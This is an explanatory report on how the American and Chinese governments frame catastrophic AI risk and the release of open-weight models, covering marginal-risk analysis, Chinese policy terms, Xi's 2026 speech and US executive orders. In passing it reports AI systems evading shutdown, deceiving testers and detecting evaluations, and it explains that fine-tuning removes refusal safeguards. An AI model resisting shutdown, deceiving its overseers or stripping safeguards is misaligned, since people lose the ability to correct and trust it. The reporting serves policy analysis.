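# How national governments frame catastrophic AI risk and where they stand on open-source AI

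## The two questions, and how a government's position can be read

National governments disagree on two questions about advanced AI: which of its dangers are grave enough to count as catastrophic, and whether a company may publish a powerful model for anyone to download. The American and Chinese governments' answers matter most, because companies in those two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models (models that can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks). Most other governments are deciding about systems built abroad. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent.

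### Which dangers count as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or to damage on a national or global scale. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future. A minister who warns of AI-assisted attacks on power grids is describing a catastrophic risk without taking a position on extinction.

Such harm could come from misuse, when people deliberately use an AI system to do damage. The standard example is a novice who gets the expert help he needs to make a biological weapon from a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. The United Nations panel concluded that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but listed the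 extent of the risk among the things science understands poorly.

Loss of control, by contrast, means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody has a reliable way to stop them. For example, an AI agent, a program that plans and acts with little supervision, might evade a shutdown order and keep working. According to the same panel, AI systems in laboratory settings have already violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those experiments show a tendency under test conditions but provide little evidence of how likely a full loss of control is.

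### Weights, and what a developer publishes

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, but usually not the training data or the full code. Strictly speaking, an open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild the model.

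Officials and journalists often use "open source" for models that are only open-weight, so a speech praising open-source AI may refer only to downloadable weights. Some developers also publish weights under licences that restrict what people may do with them. The table gives the United Nations panel's ratings, with examples from Bengio and colleagues.

| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
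| What outsiders receive | Nothing substantial | The final weights | Weights and some or all of the means to reproduce them |
| Outsiders' control | None | Medium | Medium to high |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | The greatest, but still insufficient | Almost none | Almost none |
| Example | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | BLOOM (BigScience), though its licence restricts some uses |

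Governments disagree mostly about open-weight frontier models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* gives a recent example of a capable open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026.

### The case against open release

A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but no one can reverse the release, because each person who downloads the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face has a complete working model. If someone discovers a danger a month later, the site can delete the files. Bengio and colleagues note that this will stop many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

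Developers build in safeguards by training their models to refuse certain requests. The effects of that training are stored in the weights that the public downloads, so fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can undo them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples is enough, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write them. Some developers have tried "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but researchers have broken leading versions of it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, which keeps most people out, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the result for less skilled users to run.

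The best available defence seems to be keeping hazardous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences developers add after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. This defence is incomplete because a user can give the model the missing information later.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that operates a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, suspend accounts and fix a flaw for all its customers at once. It can do none of this for a model that people run on their own computers. Closed models have weaknesses too. Users trick them into giving forbidden answers, thieves may try to steal the weights (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025), and rivals can imitate them through distillation,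 training one model on the outputs of another.

Nearly all of this concerns misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their account of the risks that open release makes worse, because no substantial evidence shows that it does so. That reasoning calls for some caution, since their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models and so has an interest in the conclusion. An absence of evidence is also weaker than evidence of safety. If an agent did escape supervision, its developer could not switch off the copies on other people's machines. Even so, a government's answer to one question does not settle its answer to the other. A government that fears loss of control intensely may have no particular objection to open weights, and one that restricts open weights may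 be concerned only about hackers and terrorists.

### The case for it

Much of the argument for open weights starts from the same facts. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so no supplier can cut off the person who has it. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, an American developer of closed models, to block non-Americans from its most powerful systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Anthropic took both offline because screening users proved so complicated. OpenAI soon agreed to let the government approve every customer for its newest model. None of this would have affected a business running an open model on its own hardware. The United Nations panel calls this a sovereignty advantage, and adds that sensitive data can stay in the country.

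Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Some research into how models reach their answers requires access to the weights, and independent testers can try the same tampering an attacker would. But they may not do so, or may not find the flaws. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argued in *Open-Access AI* that open weights deliver less accountability, innovation and democratization than their advocates claim.

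Low cost is perhaps the most obvious attraction of open models. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while a download is often free and the user pays only for the computers to run it. Open models now account for about a third of the world's AI work and about four per cent of the revenue, according to Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Users can also build on what they download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* stresses that anyone may write and sell the surrounding software that fits an open model to a particular task, whereas the provider of a closed model will build only a limited number of such products.

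The argument from defence is more contested. The signatories of an open letter published by Microsoft (2026) concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. With open weights, a bank or a hospital could search its own systems for flaws without sending anything to a supplier. However, the most striking example of defensive use in the United Nations panel's report involved a closed model. The makers of Firefox fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 a month the year before, with help from Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected organisations could use at the time. This is good evidence that AI helps defenders but weaker evidence that they need open weights, although the many defenders whom Anthropic did not select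 may still need them.

### Marginal risk, the test both sides appeal to

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. Suppose a new open-weight model can explain how to break into a certain kind of server. The release adds little risk if older open models explain it just as well, but it may add a great deal if only a closely monitored closed model could do so before.

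Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). As listed in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, examines existing defences, assesses the evidence for added risk, judges how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier studies of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk. They also found that people on opposite sides had often examined different steps under different assumptions, which explains some of the disagreement. Within a year, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus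 that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

People who agree on the test still disagree about its results, partly because they choose different baselines. Advocates of release compare a new open model with everything already available, including closed models that users can trick into ignoring their safeguards. Sceptics assume that someone will remove the open model's safeguards, so they compare it with closed models whose safeguards hold. How far open models trail the best closed ones therefore matters a good deal. Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest testing, with outside audits, for an open model that is more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for one that is well behind them.

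A harder problem is that the baseline rises with each release. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of some attack by 5 per cent over the level the previous one left, each looks tolerable on its own, but together they raise the chance by about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up. A government that applies the test to one release at a time could approve all ten and end up with a level of risk it would never have agreed to.

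The result also depends on who receives the model. The framework of Tse and colleagues includes a society's ability to withstand harm, so a model might be acceptable in a country with strong cybersecurity and controls on synthetic DNA orders, but unacceptable in one without them. Two governments could apply the test honestly and reach opposite conclusions. But downloads cross borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

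Governments have options between a ban and unrestricted release. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, a wider group then got access through the company's service, and the weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes similar tiers of openness. Its survey of the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

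### What each kind of evidence can show

A government seldom sets out its whole position in one document. The reader has to assemble it from sources of very uneven worth.

Speeches and official forewords show a government's priorities but don't oblige it to act. Two ministers wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kanishka Narayan, for Britain, wrote about trust, adoption, security and growth. Ashwini Vaishnaw, for India, tied safety to inclusion and asked for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power. Both had the same findings from Bengio and colleagues, so the contrast suggests what each government wanted its audience to hear. Official statements can also be a poor guide to later policy. The White House was known for opposing regulation, but in June it imposed restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that, according to Dawn, took the industry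 by surprise.

Rules carry more weight, since they bind people and usually provoke some opposition. Many take effect when the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model passes a set figure, such as 10^25, known as a training compute threshold. But a rule may never be applied. The United Nations panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding law to voluntary company commitments, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured. Open weights make enforcement harder, though perhaps less hopeless than people assume. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a commentary in favour of bans on dangerous models, points out that most users depend on Hugging Face or on cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which an American ban could reach. Such a ban could not reach a copy on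 a private disk abroad. To judge a government's position from a rule, it helps to know whom the rule binds and whether an authority has ever applied it.

Signing an international text often leaves a government free to adopt almost any policy. The declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, affirmed that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and mentioned misuse, control and cybersecurity. A state could sign it and then permit every open release, or forbid them all. Taking part in an international panel commits a government to even less. The United Nations panel has two members from the United States and two from China, but they serve in a personal capacity, and the report does not represent any government's view.

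Tests by government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provide another kind of evidence. They measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A poor result shows a weakness in the model, but not that the developer or its government intended it. The tests also have limits, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and testing an open-weight model as released gives only a lower bound on what a modified version could do. Officials also choose which models to test and which results to publish, and those choices may reveal more about policy than the scores do.

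It is easy to read too much into commercial interests. Nvidia, which hosts the letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, sells the chips these models run on and so has an apparent commercial motive. But OpenAI and Google, which lead the market in closed models, signed within a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, while Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. A prediction based only on the companies' products would have got two of the most important names wrong. The same caution applies to governments. A government whose companies profit from open models has a reason to play down the risks, but its officials may also sincerely believe that the risks are small.

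Translation is the first of two further difficulties that affect all of these sources. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English speakers heard a change of emphasis that *anquan* cannot convey. A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose between "safety" and "security", a distinction the Chinese author may not have intended. The Chinese terms for "controllable" and "loss of control" pose similar problems.

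A government also rarely has a single position. In the United States, the president, Congress, federal agencies and the states can each take a different one. In China, Party leaders, ministries and standards committees issue texts of very different authority, and foreign readers sometimes treat a company's paper as though the state had written it. The framework by Tse and colleagues is one example. It cites TC260, a national standards committee that has called for prohibited uses and security obligations to be defined more clearly for open-source models. The committee's advice is closer to official policy than the framework is, but neither is law.

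## What Chinese leaders and official documents say about catastrophic risk

Chinese officials and their advisers have written since 2021 that AI must stay under human control. Over the next five years they began to describe how people might lose that control, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke publicly about the danger. Specialists disagree about how much difference his remarks made. Chinese officials use the same few terms for runaway AI, political stability, cybersecurity and independence from foreign technology, so a statement that seems to warn about runaway AI may be about one of the other subjects.

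### From an expert committee to Xi Jinping

Officials still repeat a phrase about ensuring that AI always remains under human control. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) believes that it first appeared in the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which a committee of experts advising the Ministry of Science and Technology published in 2021. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Xi personally endorsed the phrase in October 2023 when he proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's programme for international cooperation on AI. The Initiative also included a line encouraging open-source AI and a complaint about countries that form exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development.

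The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 gave an explicit account of how humans might lose control, according to NDTV's *Explained*. The introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) explains that the standards committee TC260 drew up the framework to put Xi's Initiative into practice. The committee could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

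Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on 15 September 2025, added a possible trigger. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes an English version in which AI might undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" and then do all of those things. The framework also included a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that guides TC260's work on the framework, later posted an expert commentary on its website. NDTV reports that the commentator explained the principle as protection against threats to human survival and development. This describes existential risk without using the term, but it is an expert's interpretation, not a government decision.

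Framework 2.0 also uses the phrase "catastrophic risks", in a passage that sorts risks by source. Some risks come from flaws in models, algorithms and training data, and are inherent in the technology. Others arise when organisations build AI into networks and information services. Misuse, abuse and malicious use can then do harm in the physical world and to people's thinking, and may even lead to catastrophe. The passage therefore applies "catastrophic" to what people do with AI, and Framework 2.0 treats a system escaping control as a separate scenario.

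Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the new version of the framework about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treat it as a statement of what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think. However, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says the Chinese government drafted the framework with research organisations and leading companies. On either account, the framework shows which dangers the regulator is willing to name in public, but it is weaker evidence of what the top leadership thinks.

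In January 2026, Xi warned about loss of control while discussing future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, a body of the Party's top officials. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, describes the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments. Outsiders see only summaries of what Xi says at such sessions. As far as Arcesati knows, he first applied the term "loss of control" to AI in particular six months later, in Shanghai.

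### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in 2026, the first time he had attended in person. Sheehan calls the speech Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Much of it was a pitch to developing countries and foreign businesses, and Xi also celebrated the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

He made four main points in the speech. Countries should be open with one another and let AI drive growth. They should become more aware of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. They should not let AI wear away the diversity of the world's civilisations. And they should govern AI together, with an important role for the United Nations and practical help for poorer countries.

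Xi came closest to discussing catastrophic risk in his second observation. He asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, terms that Sheehan traces to Framework 2.0. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and in a single sentence urged governments both to prevent malicious use and to keep AI under human control at all times. Immediately afterwards, he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which Mint read as a criticism of American restrictions on chip exports. He did not mention extinction, biological weapons or superintelligence.

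His support for open source is just as brief. Under the first observation, he said that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the pairing of "open source" with "openness" goes back to a 2017 Chinese AI plan, written before large language models existed. Today the phrase covers open weights, but it keeps its older, broader sense of sharing technology. "Openness" on its own is even vaguer, since Chinese officials also use the word for trade and investment.

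Sheehan read the line as a restatement of existing policy. He had expected a warmer endorsement, because open models are China's best selling point abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded in the DigiChina collection that Xi was not ready to abandon open source, but she also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Kristy Loke gives the most enthusiastic reading in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Asia Society's report from the conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). She considers openness central to all four observations and calls it a long-term orientation, but adds that it is almost irrelevant whether it takes the form of open weights. None of the three found a promise that companies may publish every future model. In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls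 on 23 AI technologies in Announcement 48.

Xi came back to risk at the end of the speech. He quoted an old saying about wise people who adapt to change, spoke of AI's "staggering speed", and called for constant work on measures "to forestall loss of control". The official English translation links the speed and the measures less closely than Sheehan's more literal one, in which the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control. So Xi wanted safeguards to keep up with the technology, and nothing in the speech suggests that he wanted the technology to slow down.

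Sheehan found this a striking way to finish, given the audience. He suspected the old saying was a hint that China's present policy might last only as long as circumstances stayed the same, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. Partly for this reason, he hesitated to treat the open-source position as settled.

### What "safety" and "control" mean in Chinese policy

The table lists the terms that cause most of the confusion, with the range of meanings that Sheehan, Arcesati and the Asia Society's contributors describe.

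| Chinese term | Usual English | What an official may mean |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan* (安全) | Safety, security | Social stability, control of information, cybersecurity, national security, or the technical safety of a model |
| *kekong* (可控) | Controllable | Political control, reliance on Chinese technology, dependable industrial systems, or human control over AI |
| *shikong* (失控) | Loss of control | AI that escapes human direction, or an AI-run industrial system that goes wrong |
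| *neisheng* (内生) risks | Inherent, intrinsic | Dangers from within the technology, such as faulty models or poor training data |
| *yansheng* (衍生) risks | Secondary, derivative | Wider harm that follows from the use or abuse of AI |

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it difficult to translate. Early in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Xi (2026) asked how people can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators chose "security", while the newsletter Sinocism chose "safety". The same word appears in the Chinese names of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the cybersecurity committee TC260, and the Ministry of State Security.

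The meaning of *kekong* has changed. In the 2010s, according to Sheehan, officials used it loosely to mean state control over the chips, software and other technology that AI depends on. Explicit references to humans losing control of AI appeared in the early 2020s, and officials now also apply the word to industrial machinery. The longer phrase about AI remaining under human control is much clearer. Sheehan treats it as the standard expression for humanity's control over AI as a whole, and Xi used it in the same passage where he called for AI to be "controllable".

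China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI was mainly about prohibited content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models. Sheehan mentions it as a caution to AI safety specialists. It is a good reason not to assume that Xi's call for early warning and emergency response is preparation for rogue AI, because it shows what officials did the last time they turned one of these phrases into instructions.

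Chinese AI policy also has a standing formula that gives development and *anquan* equal weight. Webster connects it with Xi's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, commits the state to emphasizing both equally. An official who follows the formula can neither halt AI for safety nor ignore safety for growth, but the formula doesn't help him decide what to do about a particular model that could bring a great deal of growth and carries some chance of disaster. Webster argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open weights.

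In Shanghai, Xi used the usual formula of equal emphasis on development and safety, but foreign readers may have missed it. In the official English translation, he says only that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". This makes his commitment to safety sound stronger than it was in Chinese.

An official can also call for faster development in the name of *anquan*, which complicates the idea of giving the two equal weight. *Anquan* includes national security, and a country that depends on foreign technology may feel insecure.

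### How much changed in 2026

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the DigiChina collection that Xi's Shanghai speech marked a subtle but meaningful shift. Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. Xi gave inherent and secondary risks a prominent place in the speech, and he had spoken about AI safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. In Lu's view, officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese companies lagged, but as those companies approach the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' worries. She leaves open whether the motive is strategic or opportunistic.

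Arcesati also sees Xi's use of *shikong* as new, but she interprets it more cautiously. She doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. The phrase "inherent risks" is one possible sign of such concern, since a model with badly chosen goals has a fault in its design. In the Asia Society's report, Paul Triolo goes further than either and calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that the remarks "could have been written by me".

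Judging by the texts, Xi mostly repeated existing positions. The phrase about human control dated from 2021, and he had endorsed it in 2023. TC260 had written about loss of control in 2024 and made preventing it a principle in 2025. Xi added his authority, which counts for a good deal in China. Sheehan observes that people throughout the system quote the leader's words to win regulatory disputes and research grants.

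Some of that happened quickly, and within two months Lu's shift had at least become the standard line. On 14 September 2026 TC260 released Framework 3.0, which replaced version 2.0. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives the framework's guiding principles as stronger risk awareness and AI that is safe and controllable, almost word for word the heading of Xi's second observation. A day later reporters asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about American researchers' warnings of catastrophe. His answer, reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), closely followed the end of the Shanghai speech, including the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control".

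Sheehan and Webster caution against assuming that Xi means by that line what a Western safety researcher would. Neither denies that he wants to prevent a rogue AI, and Webster says such a disaster would certainly be among the things Xi hopes to avoid. But they argue that the words cover much else, and Framework 3.0 supports this reading. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, the framework counts supply chains cut by foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. It also lists threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare (attempts to manipulate what a population believes), damage to cultural diversity and the limits that carbon targets impose. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to choose sides. If an American chip ban counts as an inherent risk, Xi's use of the phrase isn't good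 evidence that he was thinking about alignment.

The same document does cover alignment failures, however. OhmyNews reports that it analyses cases in which models deceived their testers and refused to shut down, and Mint also found that deception had been added to its account of what AI can do. It recommends administrative remedies, under which each AI agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when it goes out of service. The commentator compares this to personnel management. These measures specify what "human control" would mean in practice, which the speeches do not.

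In the week of the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal, published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") under a pen name used for commentaries (Wen, 2026). Arcesati reads the essay as defining human control broadly, to include keeping human judgement and power intact. People could lose control in this sense by leaving too many decisions to systems that work as intended, even if no machine disobeyed them.

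Alvin Wang Graylin is the most sceptical of the specialists. In his part of the Asia Society report, he writes that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output. He therefore thinks foreign proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain traction, while proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks may do better. His evidence is mainly private conversations, some of them with people close to the regulators. Readers can't check these, but they may be a better guide to daily practice than a keynote speech. The emergency-response document and the passage in Framework 2.0 that links catastrophe with misuse also support his view. But Graylin also found that Chinese attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse was comparatively limited, so the proposals he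 prefers would also have little existing work to build on.

An essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gives him partial support. It came out on 13 September 2026, and World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* lists the six threats that Chen described:

- hostile forces that use deepfakes and fabricated stories to undermine political security
- cheaper and more powerful cyberattacks
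- foreign intelligence services that use AI to collect secrets and personal data
- countries that exploit their lead in AI through trade blacklists, technology controls, monopolised standards and closed-source ecosystems
- technology that outruns the government's ability to regulate it
- the transformation of warfare

Thorbecke observes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that human extinction does not appear on Chen's list of risks. Chen put cyberattacks second, which fits Graylin's forecast that China would rather talk about misuse. But Chen worries largely about misuse by foreign adversaries, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as examples of the danger. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by World Journal, concluded that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with an opponent. That would make joint work on misuse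 harder than Graylin hopes. Chen's emphasis may partly reflect his job, since a minister of state security can be expected to write about spies and subversion.

Chen's fourth threat also bears on open weights, because Chen saw the closed ecosystems of foreign companies as a threat to China. In the American debate, by contrast, people who fear catastrophe often want the most powerful models to stay closed.

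That September several American AI executives called for slower AI development, and Chinese officials and state media rejected the idea. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported the refusal alongside Chen's essay. The state newspaper China Daily called the executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Guo, the spokesman, complained of "fearmongering" a day before he repeated Xi's words about AI getting out of control. The two statements are compatible, because in July Xi had accepted the danger but asked for better safeguards rather than a pause. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

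Slowing AI development can still be discussed publicly in China. People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, printed an interview in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it would be better to slow the pace a little and build firm foundations for safety than to rush humanity into a disaster it could not undo.

*Qiushi* published the starkest warning in mid-November 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Sheehan called the article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is also much closer to the Western idea of misalignment than anything Xi said in Shanghai, because the danger lies in the AI's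 own goals. This makes Graylin's forecast look weaker, although the article may express only the journal's view and does not call for a slowdown. Three days later, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

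## What American administrations have said about catastrophic risk

In 2023 President Biden ordered AI companies to report on models that might help people build weapons or might evade human control. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and for the next year his officials mainly attributed AI's dangers to foreign adversaries. They said more about the dangers in 2026, after American models became very good at hacking. By November Trump was telling other leaders that AI had "some bad elements", although in the same speech he promised to block any attempt to control it.

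An official can fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and still think regulation would do more harm than good, or favour national rules and oppose a global regulator. These positions sound contradictory partly because people tend to treat three claims as one: that the danger is real, that regulation is the remedy, and that the remedy should be international.

### The Biden order of October 2023

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and the next president can withdraw it. Biden signed one on AI on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), defines a class of "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if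 someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

- make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets
- evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

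The final example is a form of loss of control, so Biden placed loss of control beside biological weapons in an official definition almost a year before the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its own explicit account. The wording is fairly cautious, describing what a model can do without addressing whether a model would try to escape or whether humanity might go extinct.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

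The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can be sure which dangerous abilities a model will have before its developer trains and tests it. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These thresholds are easy to apply because a developer can calculate a model's training operations in advance. But a model trained with less computing power could still be dangerous, and its developer would not have had to report it.

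Companies above the threshold had to tell the government what training they planned, how they protected the weights from theft, and what they found when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. He did not require a licence, and a company that reported alarming results could still legally release the model. His administration accepted that the danger was real, but its main compulsory measure was this reporting requirement.

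### Revocation, Paris and the Action Plan

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he did so in an order entitled Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions. The title suggests that he objected to Biden's policy, but we can't tell from it whether he thought the dangers were imaginary. Three days later he signed a replacement, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). It also gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

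Vice President JD Vance told foreign governments about the new approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and ensuring that AI helps workers. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

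Vance's best-known line, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), was that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a concession that Hodges (2025) noted with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

Vance was more specific about foreign governments. According to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile states of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He also said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and intelligence services, and promised to block such efforts "full stop". Most of these harms are political or military, and none requires an AI system to escape human control.

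The action plan followed in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an unofficial annotated copy, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government rather than to companies. The plan covers catastrophic risk in a few passages, mostly under the heading of national security.

The plan warns that the most powerful models may soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also says American models are likely to show in advance what capabilities adversaries will have. It therefore asks CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate leading American models together with their developers, and to check foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malicious behaviour. To address the risk that people might use AI to make dangerous pathogens, the plan proposes screening customers who order synthetic DNA, which restricts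 access to materials rather than to models.

The plan comes closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on research. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes government funding for work on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), control and robustness. The concern is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. A safety researcher worried about rogue AI could ask for much the same research, but the plan presents the problem as an obstacle to adopting AI and does not discuss systems that deceive their operators to avoid oversight.

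The plan kept the concern about weapons and cyberattacks from Biden's order but gave much less weight to evasion of human control. It left cooperation with developers voluntary. It also encouraged open models, so the administration evidently didn't think these risks justified a general restriction on publishing weights.

### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was very good at finding vulnerabilities in software and computer systems. Such a model can help defenders fix vulnerabilities and attackers exploit them. Cyberattacks had been on American lists of AI dangers for years, but now officials had to deal with a specific American product.

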